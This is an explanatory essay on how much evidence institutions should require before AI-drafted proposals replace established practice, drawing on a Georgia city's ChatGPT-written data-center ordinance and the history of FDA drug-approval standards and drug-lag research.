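# How Strict the Evidence Bar Should Be Before an AI System's Proposals Override Established Practice

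## What it means for an AI proposal to replace established practice

An evidence bar is the kind and amount of evidence that an institution requires before it changes what it does. Drug regulators have a formal bar, while most other institutions apply an unwritten one, as when a committee asks for a pilot or a manager asks whether anyone else has tried the idea. AI systems now devise treatments, rules and policies quickly and in large numbers, and the people who receive them must decide how much evidence to require. A bar that is too low lets in harmful changes, and one that is too high keeps out improvements. A proposal here means a specific change that an AI system has devised or largely written, and established practice means whatever the institution does now, whether or not anyone has tested it.

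### An ordinance in Kingsland, Georgia

Kingsland is a city of about 20,000 people near Georgia's Atlantic coast. Lee Spell has been its city manager, the official who runs the administration for the elected council, since 2014. Information about Spell's use of AI comes from the reporter Steven Hsieh, who sent 150 records requests to more than 120 American local governments, asking for the chatbot transcripts behind their rules and policies. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French digest of the investigation, reports that some refused and many never answered. Spell was the only city manager to hand over a full account history, which contained 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh described them in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, published in November 2026 in Transformer, a newsletter on AI.

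In December 2025, Spell pasted into ChatGPT a set of data-center rules being discussed in DeKalb County, elsewhere in Georgia, and asked for a version for Kingsland. Guillaud reports that Spell accepted the chatbot's suggestions within minutes and added no wording of his own. The ordinance sorted data centers by size and confined the large ones to industrial zones. It also required a special permit, a distance of 500 feet from residential zoning (300 in some cases), noise limits, and closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of constantly drawing more. The mayor and council adopted it on March 9, 2026 (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026), by a vote of 3–0. Before the vote, one council member praised the work but admitted not knowing who wrote it (Raw Story, *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'*, 2026). Nobody had told the council that a chatbot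 wrote it, and the city had no written policy on AI, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centers. In April, Spell met with a local river-protection group and learned that the city had held no public hearing on the ordinance. Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions. Later that day, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword a follow-up email so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. The businessman withdrew his request after the commander of the nearby naval submarine base objected. The Current GA (2026) reported criticism that the city might have violated state law on public meetings. In early May, the city published a notice in which Spell apologized for an unintentional "procedural oversight", and staff proposed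 suspending the ordinance for 90 days. Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

Some of the faults were ChatGPT's. Spell had given it the job of fitting the rules to Kingsland, but the ordinance sent large data centers to light and "heavy industrial" zones, and Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) shows that DeKalb's own draft refers to light and heavy industrial districts, so the phrase very probably came from the source text. The ordinance also let the city manager waive the closed-loop cooling requirement. That is a policy choice a council might reasonably make, but there is no sign that this council discussed it.

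The officials were responsible for the missing hearing, though Spell maintains that the law may not have required one. They were also responsible for not checking the draft against the zoning code and not disclosing who wrote it. Officials also make the procedural mistake without AI. In November 2025 another Georgia county rescinded its data-center ordinances over doubts that it had passed them legally, and GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers* (2025) gives no indication that a chatbot was involved.

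Other Kingsland rules came about in the same way, and in these the chatbot filled gaps in Spell's instructions, a fault that is harder to catch. In October 2025, a session of about three minutes produced an ordinance on water backflow (dirty water running back into the supply), a schedule of fees and a staff guide. ChatGPT offered each further document, and Spell answered "yes". The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The water superintendent later told Hsieh that a $25 annual fee in it should have been a one-time charge. A rule on tiny houses set a minimum distance but didn't make clear whether it applied to the nearest house or the property line. When asked about certain terms in one adopted resolution, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where they came from.

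Spell's defense is that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city sees no reason to edit a text that already meets its needs. This has some merit, since an unedited text isn't necessarily bad and towns copied their neighbors' ordinances long before chatbots existed. The rescission also doesn't prove that the data-center rules were worse than having none. They were in force too briefly for anyone to find out, and the council withdrew them in a dispute that was largely about procedure. The main problem is that nobody seems to have asked what the rules would do for Kingsland compared with the code it already had. DeKalb County spent about a year on the text that Kingsland borrowed, was still changing it in June 2026 (the required distance from homes rose from 500 feet to 750), and then voted it down unanimously.

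### How often officials draft laws with AI

AI use in public offices is now common. The AI Governance Institute reports that more than 40% of American public-sector employees used AI tools for work in 2025. Among state legislative staff, the share rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures survey cited by The Economist (2026). Preliminary figures in *Implementing AI in parliaments*, by the IPU, the international association of parliaments, put the share of parliaments using AI at 88%. These numbers cover every kind of use, including transcription and email, so they give only an upper limit on how many people use AI to draft rules.

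Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. They trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and on machine-written versions of the same texts, then ran it on recent texts from Britain and Sweden. Undisclosed machine writing rose steadily in both parliaments from 2022. According to a summary of the research, *Calls for greater transparency*, 243 of about 4,200 British motions contained AI-assisted passages, as did nearly 10% of Swedish motions in the 2025–26 session, and no member had disclosed it. The classifier will sometimes be wrong because it infers authorship from style. Few motions ever become law, so these figures don't measure AI use in legislation either.

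Using AI to draft a proposal is different from letting it decide what the proposal should contain. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* finds wide adoption of AI in the US Congress but no change in what bills propose, so members and their staff apparently still choose the policy and use AI for the wording. House rules do not forbid this, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. But the House office that turns members' ideas into statutory language spends longer repairing AI-drafted bills than it would need to write them afresh, according to an anonymous source in The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. In Everett, Washington, a city employee came closer to handing over the substance by uploading a draft ordinance on tenant protection and asking ChatGPT which policy questions the city should consider, according to chat logs reported in OPB's *Washington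 city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). A councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, handed over the substance entirely in June 2023, when he submitted a bill on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written. He revealed this only six months later, as Unbias the News recounts.

The number of rules now in force whose substance came from an AI system is therefore unknown. Officials seldom disclose an AI system's role, and Hsieh's requests for that information produced little. Kingsland, the city whose manager answered, may be typical or extreme.

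### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Proposals can come to almost any institution. The ordinance below is Kingsland's and the other three are illustrations:

- A treatment rule: start antibiotics for suspected blood infection at a lower test reading than the ward uses now.
- An ordinance: allow large data centers only in industrial zones, 500 feet from residential areas.
- An allocation rule: offer public housing by predicted risk of homelessness instead of time on the waiting list.
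- An operating procedure: inspect a water utility's valves in order of predicted wear instead of on a fixed yearly round.

An institution can ask two questions in any of these cases. One is whether the AI tool is safe to use across all its tasks: whether it leaks records, how often it invents facts, and whether staff come to rely on it too heavily. The other, which is the subject here, is whether a particular proposal is better than what the institution does now. Neither answer settles the other. A chatbot that never leaked a document or misquoted a statute could still propose a setback that drives away investment and spares nobody any noise. Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation* describes an error-finder that a member of the public in Estonia built by having AI write the code. It flagged flaws in gambling legislation that let online casinos escape tax. The drafters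 had missed those flaws, though few governments would have approved the tool for official use.

Much advice on AI in government is about the tool rather than what it proposes. The AI Governance Institute recommends that a human reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before an institution approves an AI-drafted document. Spell could have met that requirement with an edit as minor as correcting a comma. Records of review help establish who is responsible, but they are not evidence of whether data centers in Kingsland would use less water. Evaluating the tool is part of evaluating the proposal only when the proposal is to let an AI system decide each case as it arises. The system's errors are then among the proposal's effects, and a fair comparison has to count them.

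An AI proposal would replace an established practice that may itself be poor. An institution can't compare the two if it demands perfection of the proposal without also evaluating the existing practice. In Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that interns aged about 20 write a good deal of legislation, and that AI might do better than some of them.

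### The two errors, in an invented example

A hypothetical ambulance service takes 200,000 urgent calls a year, and 2.0% of the patients, or 4,000, die within 30 days. An AI system proposes a new dispatch rule for deciding which ambulance goes to which call. If the rule works, the death rate falls to 1.8%, or 400 fewer deaths a year. If it fails, the rate rises to 2.1%, or 200 more deaths a year.

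The service can go wrong in two ways. A false adoption means taking up a rule that is worse than the old one, which causes 200 extra deaths a year until someone notices. A false rejection means turning down or delaying a better rule, which would have prevented 400 deaths a year. People are much less likely to notice a false rejection, because the service goes on recording its usual 4,000 deaths a year, whereas extra deaths under a new rule lead people to look for the cause. The probability of success at which adoption becomes the better bet depends on the relative size of the two losses, and a line of algebra gives the formula.

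Trying the rule for a month and counting deaths would provide little evidence of its effect. An average month has about 333 deaths, and chance alone moves the count by more than 18 in roughly one month out of three. The harmful version of the rule would add about 17. Winter and influenza would also change the count. In a randomized trial, the service addresses these seasonal effects by assigning calls, districts or weeks by lot to the new rule or the old one. With enough assignments, the two groups differ systematically only in the rule, so a difference in deaths beyond what chance would explain can be attributed to it.

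The service has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as more than chance. It does this by setting a significance level, which is the chance that a test passes a proposal that makes no difference. At a 5% level, about five in a hundred useless dispatch rules would pass. If the test looks for benefit, a harmful rule is less likely to pass, but it still can. The chance that a rule that passed is good also depends on the share of tested rules that were good to begin with, so a 5% level does not mean that this chance is 95%.

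Power is the chance that a proposal with a real benefit of a stated size passes the test. If a trial has 80% power to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, a rule that produces that fall has a one in five chance of failing, and if the service then drops the rule, that is a false rejection. For a trial of fixed size and design, a stricter significance level means lower power. Improving both usually requires more patients, which takes time, and most callers remain under the old rule while the trial runs.

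To save time, institutions often use a surrogate outcome, a quick measure that stands in for the result that matters, as a blood count may stand in for survival. For the ambulance service, the obvious surrogate is response time, which it knows within the hour. But a dispatch rule could shorten the average response time and still increase deaths if ambulances reached many minor cases sooner and cardiac arrests a little later.

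### Why drug approval is the comparison

The law has required medicine to work with these ideas for decades, and medicine resembles the ambulance service or the council in three ways. First, the party making the proposal has an interest in it. A drug's sponsor profits from approval, and whoever runs an AI system usually gains something from adoption, even if only saved hours of work (in Kingsland the draft also gave the manager's office a new power). Second, harm may show late, after thousands of people have taken the drug or lived under the rule. Third, a public body has to decide before it can know the outcome. For drugs, American law requires the sponsor to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, mainly from controlled trials. Kingsland had no such requirement, so the manager could bring the council a finished text and no evidence. The comparison is limited because a pill is the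 same in every pharmacy, while a dispatch rule depends on local roads, crews and hospitals, and a council can hardly apply a zoning ordinance to every second household. But drug regulators have kept records, and they have made both kinds of error many times under standards that they tightened and loosened over the years.

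## How drug regulators set the standard of proof and moved it

Until 1938, American companies could sell a medicine without testing it. A 1906 law let the government act only after a drug was on sale, mostly against false labels. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now approves drugs for sale, the power to demand evidence, and in 1962 it expanded that power. Since then, the FDA has used it more and more flexibly.

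### 1938: evidence of safety

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had until then taken as tablets or powder. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavor, look and smell but not its toxicity, and no law required it to do more. Over 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied, falsely, that it contained alcohol.

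Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. A company now had to test a new drug and file an application showing that it was safe for the use on its label. The application took effect automatically if FDA raised no objection within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. The company didn't have to show that the drug worked, so it could legally sell one that was safe but ineffective.

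### 1962: evidence that a drug works

Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company put on sale in 1957 and that many women took for nausea in pregnancy. It damaged about 10,000 children before birth, often leaving them with shortened or missing limbs, and the company withdrew it in November 1961. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the American application, kept finding the safety data inadequate, and each request for more restarted the 60-day review period. The American applicant had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, and the tablets injured a small number of American children.

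So the safety requirement of 1938 had worked, if narrowly. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a rule requiring evidence of effectiveness would not have kept it out. That rule grew out of hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding since 1959, where some witnesses complained that patients were paying for medicines of no proven value. Kefauver's bill was in trouble until newspapers reported the thalidomide story in the summer of 1962. Congress passed it that October, with additions, as the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962).

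Some of the act's provisions do address the thalidomide problem. FDA could now require animal tests before a company gave a new drug to people, and researchers had to obtain their patients' consent, with some exceptions. A new drug could no longer go on sale just because FDA hadn't objected. The agency had to approve it first, and had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. But the most consequential provision required FDA to refuse any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness.

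US Congress defined "substantial evidence" as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Qualified experts had to carry out these investigations, and such experts had to be able to conclude from them, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug would have the effect its label claims. A doctor's good experience with a drug, however long, does not meet this definition because it has no control group. According to FDA's regulations, a control group is needed because patients often recover without treatment, some feel better because they expect to, and doctors who hope for a result tend to see it.

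The definition requires a drug to do what its maker claims on the label, which is often tested against a placebo (a dummy pill). The drug need not work better than the treatment doctors already use. That is tolerable for drugs because doctors can still choose an older drug after a new one is approved. It would be a poor test for the ambulance service's dispatch rule, which would replace the old rule for every caller.

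The 1962 definition does not give a number of trials. It uses the plural "investigations", which people generally took to mean two, according to the notice announcing FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). This reading also made scientific sense, because a second trial guards against a lucky result and, if its design differs from the first, against a flaw that nobody noticed. Because the two-trial rule was always an interpretation, FDA could later move away from it with little change to the statute.

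### Old drugs under the new bar

The 1962 law also reached backwards. Companies had brought thousands of products to market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. US Congress treated these as approved but gave their makers only two years' grace, after which FDA could withdraw a product for lack of substantial evidence that it worked. (Some older products, which had never needed an application, escaped as long as their labels stayed the same.)

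In 1966 FDA engaged the National Academy of Sciences to review drugs already on the market. Panels of specialists judged each product claim by claim, using published studies, the companies' files and the panelists' own knowledge. FDA then made the final decisions, some of which companies fought. Upjohn went to court to keep Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, on the market after reviewers found no good evidence that the pair worked better than one of them alone. The company pointed to the drug's wide acceptance among doctors, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success and medical acceptance were not substantial evidence. In 1973 the Supreme Court also declined to rely on doctors' impressions in a case involving another company.

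By 1984 FDA had taken final action on 3,443 products and had found 1,051 of them, about 31%, not effective. These results show how often established practice can fail when an institution tests it later. Doctors had prescribed these products for years, patients had paid for them, and most of these people presumably believed that they worked.

"Not effective" meant that a product lacked the required evidence, not that anyone had proved it did nothing. Some makers may have dropped a cheap product rather than pay for a trial. The panels also relied partly on their members' clinical judgment, so they could have passed products that a modern trial would fail. The 31% doesn't carry over to hospital routines or zoning codes, for which nobody has done a comparable review. The more general lesson, that long use gave FDA little evidence of whether a product worked, does carry over.

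The review also shows that removing an established practice is much harder than refusing a new one. From 1962, a new drug could not reach the market without evidence, but an old one could stay there for up to two decades while panels, the agency and the courts worked through the list.

### 1997: one trial and confirmatory evidence

Patients pushed in the other direction. By the late 1980s people with AIDS were dying while drugs that might help them were still in trials, and in October 1988 activists protesting the delay surrounded FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Under regulations it issued that year, the agency would use broad scientific judgment in applying its standards to treatments for life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases, especially where patients had no satisfactory alternative. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, a kind of provisional adoption.

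Congress relaxed the standard more generally in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. The act also renewed the fees that companies pay for the review of their applications, and both companies and patient groups wanted faster decisions. The act kept the 1962 definition of substantial evidence but added that FDA may accept one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation together with "confirmatory evidence" if it determines, "based on relevant science", that they are enough to establish effectiveness. Congress left that choice to FDA and did not define confirmatory evidence. FDA published guidance with examples in 1998.

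The exception gradually became ordinary practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies behind an approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Industry paid for a growing share of the studies, and the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, supported fewer. The most common number is a coarse measure, since many approvals could still have rested on several studies. But Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, similarly says that more than half of approvals already relied on a single trial with supporting evidence before the agency announced any change.

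### The one-trial default of 2026

On February 18, 2026, the two-trial rule lost its official standing as well. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its center for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that the agency would now expect one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). That evidence could include knowledge of how the drug works, results in a related disease, animal models, and records from ordinary care.

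Their argument starts from how much a second trial reduces the chance that an ineffective drug passes by luck. Drug trials commonly use a 5% significance level split evenly between benefit and harm, so a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. Out of 10,000 such drugs, about 250 would pass one trial. The chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, so about 6 would pass both.

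The calculation assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it ran four and submitted the best two, the chance that at least two would succeed by luck is about 36 in 10,000, nearly six times as high. FDA helps guard against this by examining all relevant trials, including the failures. The calculation also accounts only for chance. If both trials share a flaw, such as a control group on an outdated treatment, a useless drug can pass both quite easily.

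Prasad and Makary don't dispute the arithmetic. They reply that companies no longer test inert substances at random. Laboratories work out a drug's mechanism in detail before a large trial begins, and the agency can see whether the drug changes the biochemistry that it should change. In statistical terms, more of the drugs that enter pivotal trials should be good ones. How much that matters can be worked out for 1,000 drugs, if each trial has 90% power and a drug either has the intended effect or has none:

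| Share of tested drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Inert drugs that pass | Inert share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 10% | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 50% | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 50% | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

When one drug in ten is effective, a second trial keeps out about 22 inert drugs and wrongly rejects 9 effective ones. When half are effective, it keeps out about 12 and rejects 45. So if Prasad and Makary are right about modern drug development, a second trial now keeps out fewer inert drugs and rejects more effective ones than it used to. If they are wrong, one approved drug in five could be inert. The dispute is largely about how well knowledge of a mechanism predicts success in patients.

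They offer one example, imatinib, a leukemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. The biology was well understood, and deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the change shows in national cancer statistics. A second trial would have added little. But they chose imatinib knowing it had succeeded, so it can't show how many drugs with an equally convincing mechanism failed. It is also an awkward example because blood counts are a surrogate outcome, and they name reliance on a surrogate as a reason for requiring further trials.

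Prasad and Makary also expect that dropping one pivotal trial, which costs roughly $30 million to $150 million and can take years, will bring more drugs to market and may weaken the industry's argument for high prices. They add that two bad trials are worse than one good one, which is true but is a reason to demand better trials, whatever their number. They also predict that reviewers with a single trial to examine will examine it more closely, but they give no data for this.

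The saving also depends on how large the single trial is. One trial could match the 6-in-10,000 protection by using a much stricter significance level, but by the usual sample-size formula it would need a little under twice as many patients as an ordinary trial to have 90% power. Califf recalls working on large heart attack and heart failure trials that essentially met the two-trial criteria by themselves. A trial that large saves some overheads but few patients. Most of the saving that Prasad and Makary promise comes from running one trial of ordinary size and relying on other evidence in place of a second.

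### The critics

Much of the criticism was about how the two officials had made the decision. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, collected responses on the day of publication. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked what data the decision was based on and whether anyone had consulted companies, patients, foreign regulators or the agency's own drug center. Pitts thought the policy needed a detailed explanation rather than a two-page opinion piece, and that staff could hardly apply it without knowing its basis. The week before, Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer center, had told The Wall Street Journal that the policy and the way it became public were among Pazdur's reasons for leaving.

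This is more than a complaint about manners. An evidence bar works partly by telling companies in advance what they will have to produce, and two officials who can lower it in a journal article can raise it again the same way. Prasad and Makary did want to end uncertainty, since companies had been unsure when the agency would accept a single trial. But they kept the right to demand a second one if the mechanism is vague or nonspecific, if the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or if the trial has some weakness. An industry expert who spoke to Al-Faruque anonymously doubted that this made matters any clearer. (Most rules that an AI system might write for a council or a hospital would fall under at least one of those exceptions.)

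The critics agreed less about the substance of the policy. Califf found the article's other criteria for a credible trial reasonable, but wanted details of the surveillance that was supposed to follow approval. The industry expert was willing to let FDA try the policy and reverse it if safety problems increased over the next five years or so. That test would be sensible if the agency were set up to carry it out. Reports from doctors would show a rise in side effects, but a rise in the number of useless drugs would be much harder to detect, because a patient whose drug does nothing looks like a patient whose disease has taken its course. Kaplan worries more broadly that fewer studies, more of them sponsored by industry, weaken the evidence on both safety and effectiveness.

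### The draft guidance and the change of leadership

Makary resigned in May 2026, and AJMC's *Makary to Resign as FDA Commissioner* (2026) lists the move from two trials to one among the major changes of his tenure. Prasad had also left the biologics center by June. The policy has so far remained in place. On June 24, under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, the agency published a revised draft of its guidance on substantial evidence. Pitts had said that this guidance should accompany such an announcement.

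The draft is more demanding than the article and never uses the word "default". FDA describes two ways to qualify with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the agency generally expects to come from other controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Or it can run a "highly persuasive" trial, in which case the early-phase results that justified starting it may be enough confirmation. Such a trial typically has a broad population, a control group on current treatment and an outcome that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible illness. Prasad and Makary put knowledge of the drug's mechanism near the center of their case, but the draft presents it mainly as something FDA may accept in critical settings, for example when a single faulty gene causes the disease.

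The draft also makes the significance level depend on how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. FDA warns that the usual 2.5% level may let too many useless drugs through when that probability is low, as it does in the first row of the table. For severe or rare diseases without good treatments, the agency may accept a looser level, weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. This approach is more careful than a fixed one-trial or two-trial rule, though the draft gives no figures for what counts as a low probability.

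The new draft raises the bar slightly in one respect. FDA removed the 2019 draft's discussion of when a single trial could be the legal and scientific equivalent of two, because it may have caused confusion. A company with one trial now needs confirmatory evidence in every case. The larger change is in emphasis. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads the draft as making one trial the normal plan, and says FDA could have to justify any demand for a second.

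FDA still labeled the draft guidance "Not for implementation" in late August. Comments were due by September 22, and FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The 1998 guidance stays in place until it does, and even the final version will not bind the agency or companies. The statute has not changed since 1997.

In July, acting commissioner Diamantas said that certain policies Makary had announced in other journal articles were not official, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The examples concerned cell therapies and treatments tailored to single patients, and did not include the one-trial article. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) reports that Diamantas promised a return to conventional guidance in an unreleased letter to a member of Congress.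 Diamantas is now leaving too. According to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026), the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner on November 30, after the White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent post. Finishing the guidance will therefore fall to Brenner, the agency's third leader in a year.

### What moved the bar

Visible deaths led Congress to raise the bar in 1938 and 1962, and again in 2007, when it strengthened the monitoring of approved drugs after the painkiller Vioxx was found to cause heart attacks. The new rules did not always address the failure that prompted them. Sulfanilamide led to a test that would have caught it, but the requirement adopted after thalidomide was for proof of effectiveness, which had already been proposed before the disaster.

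Organized patients and the cost of trials led regulators to lower the standard of proof. People with AIDS could identify who was dying for lack of a drug, which people harmed by the rejection of an effective drug can rarely do, and companies could calculate the cost of each additional trial. New science made the case for relaxing the rules more respectable in 1997 and was the main argument in 2026. That argument is weaker than it looks, because neither the article nor the draft measures how often a convincing mechanism has led to a drug that works.

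None of these decisions seems to have begun with a count of both errors. The review of pre-1962 drugs was the one large count of useless drugs, and it came after Congress had acted, as did the economists' estimates of lives lost to delay. An institution that receives proposals from an AI system has even fewer checks on where it sets the bar. Few of the people who would gain from a better dispatch rule know that anyone has proposed one, so they don't organize, while whoever runs the system can say how many hours and how much money a trial would take. Until something visibly goes wrong, most of the pressure is to lower the bar.

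## What delay and premature adoption have cost in medicine

About ten years after Congress passed the 1962 law, researchers began to measure how much it had harmed patients by delaying treatments. Most compared Americans with the British, or with Americans of an earlier decade. The harm from adopting treatments too soon took longer to establish, because researchers first had to run controlled trials of treatments that doctors already trusted.

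### The drug lag

British regulators in the 1960s concentrated on safety and left most judgments about effectiveness to doctors. Critics of the FDA therefore used Britain to estimate what American patients were missing, and called the difference in timing the "drug lag". In *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), the pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna followed 180 new drugs in nine fields of medicine that reached either market between 1962 and 1971. By the end of that period, 82 were on sale in both countries. Of these, 43 had reached Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 had reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 had reached both countries in the same year. Seventy-seven drugs were on sale only in Britain, and 21 only in the United States.

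Many of the 77 could have been useless, so Wardell and Lasagna also reviewed the medical evidence on individual drugs. Some of the missing drugs mattered a good deal. Co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial combination, could save patients whose infections had resisted other drugs. The United States was the 56th country to get cromolyn sodium, which prevents some asthma attacks, and the 51st to get rifampin, one of the safest highly effective tuberculosis drugs.

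Wardell and Lasagna found little harm to set against these gains. Ibufenac and benziodarone, which Britain had accepted and later withdrew or restricted as toxic, had added a negligible amount to the total harm from drugs. In a North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, drugs or other treatment had caused 27 deaths, only two of which involved a new or recent drug. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by its caution.

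The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on timing. New drugs have few users at first, so they would cause a small share of deaths even if they were more dangerous than old ones. The authors also judged for themselves which missing drugs were valuable, and they did not convert the lag into a number of lives.

Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, show the harms of both delay and premature adoption. FDA initially approved the first of them, propranolol, only for minor uses, and did not approve it for angina until 1973, years after British doctors had adopted it. Wardell later estimated that another beta-blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, which argues for abolishing the requirement to prove effectiveness. But practolol damaged the eyes of some patients and the abdominal lining of others, and its maker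 withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975. In 1981 FDA approved a different beta-blocker, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks. American patients probably lost some benefit while waiting for beta-blockers, but they avoided the harm practolol caused.

The gap narrowed between 1972 and 1974, and nearly disappeared for antibacterial drugs, although Congress had not changed the law. Much of the lag must therefore have come from the way FDA applied the standard. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) reports that agency staff attributed part of the lag to a single official who could block heart drugs, distrusted whatever companies said, and thought doctors already had enough drugs. FDA approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972.

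### Peltzman's estimate and the replies to it

In 1973, the Chicago school economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the 1962 law's total effect in dollars. He first estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He used a simple model, based mainly on the size of the prescription market two years earlier, that matched the number of new drugs between 1948 and 1962 quite well. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual average was 16, down from 40 before the law.

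Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman next estimated how much money the law had saved patients by keeping out ineffective drugs. If exaggerated claims had been driving demand for such drugs, demand should have fallen as doctors learned how well the drugs worked. Peltzman compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and inferred that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before the law.

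According to Seidman, patients gained about $100 million a year from buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and about $50 million more because competition weakened. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, in the dollars of the time. Peltzman also estimated, more roughly, the law's effect on safety by comparing the harm of an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide with the harm of delaying a major advance. For example, a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have led to about 13,000 deaths.

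FDA officials responded at Senate hearings in early 1973. They pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, which Peltzman's model had already allowed for. They also argued that the number of important drugs had held steady for 22 years, so only marginal ones had disappeared. Peltzman later answered that the agency's criteria for importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list did show a significant shift. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly demanded the name of one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned practolol and another beta-blocker, but objected that his estimate depended as much on drugs that could not be named because nobody had developed them.

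FDA's position was not much better supported. Its officials said that no drug "known to be safe and effective" was missing from the American market, but, as Seidman notes, they counted a drug as known to be effective only if its evidence met FDA's standard. They refused to put a dollar value on a life and measured neither the benefits nor the costs of regulation, but still asserted that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

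The weakest step in Peltzman's argument is the inference from steady demand, which works only if doctors can tell from experience that a drug is useless. Seidman doubts that they generally can without large controlled experiments. The review of pre-1962 drugs supports that doubt, since nearly a third of the products lacked evidence of effectiveness after years of sales, so Peltzman probably underestimated what the law saved. The fall in the number of new drugs is a firmer result, but the model has too few variables to establish how much of the fall the law caused.

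Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that the FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while its extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* uses these figures to argue against mandatory proof of effectiveness. But Gieringer compared the FDA with foreign regulators, who also kept drugs off the market. The estimate therefore supports, at most, lowering the FDA's bar to their level, not removing it.

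### What faster review was worth

In 1992, Congress tried to shorten FDA's drug reviews by charging drug companies fees that the agency would use to meet deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Using drug sales, review times and the dates on which unsafe drugs left the market, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that faster drug review gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 additional years of life through earlier access. They also calculated what they call an extreme upper bound on the loss, about 56,000 life-years, by assuming that faster review caused every safety withdrawal since the program began and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is 2.5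 times that bound.

This is probably the best evidence that delay does great harm, but Philipson and colleagues calculated the life-years from sales rather than by counting patients who survived. They used sales to estimate the monetary value of earlier access, then converted it into years of life. A useless drug that sold well and stayed on the market would therefore add to the estimated gain. It would also be missing from their bound on the loss, which covers only drugs withdrawn for safety reasons.

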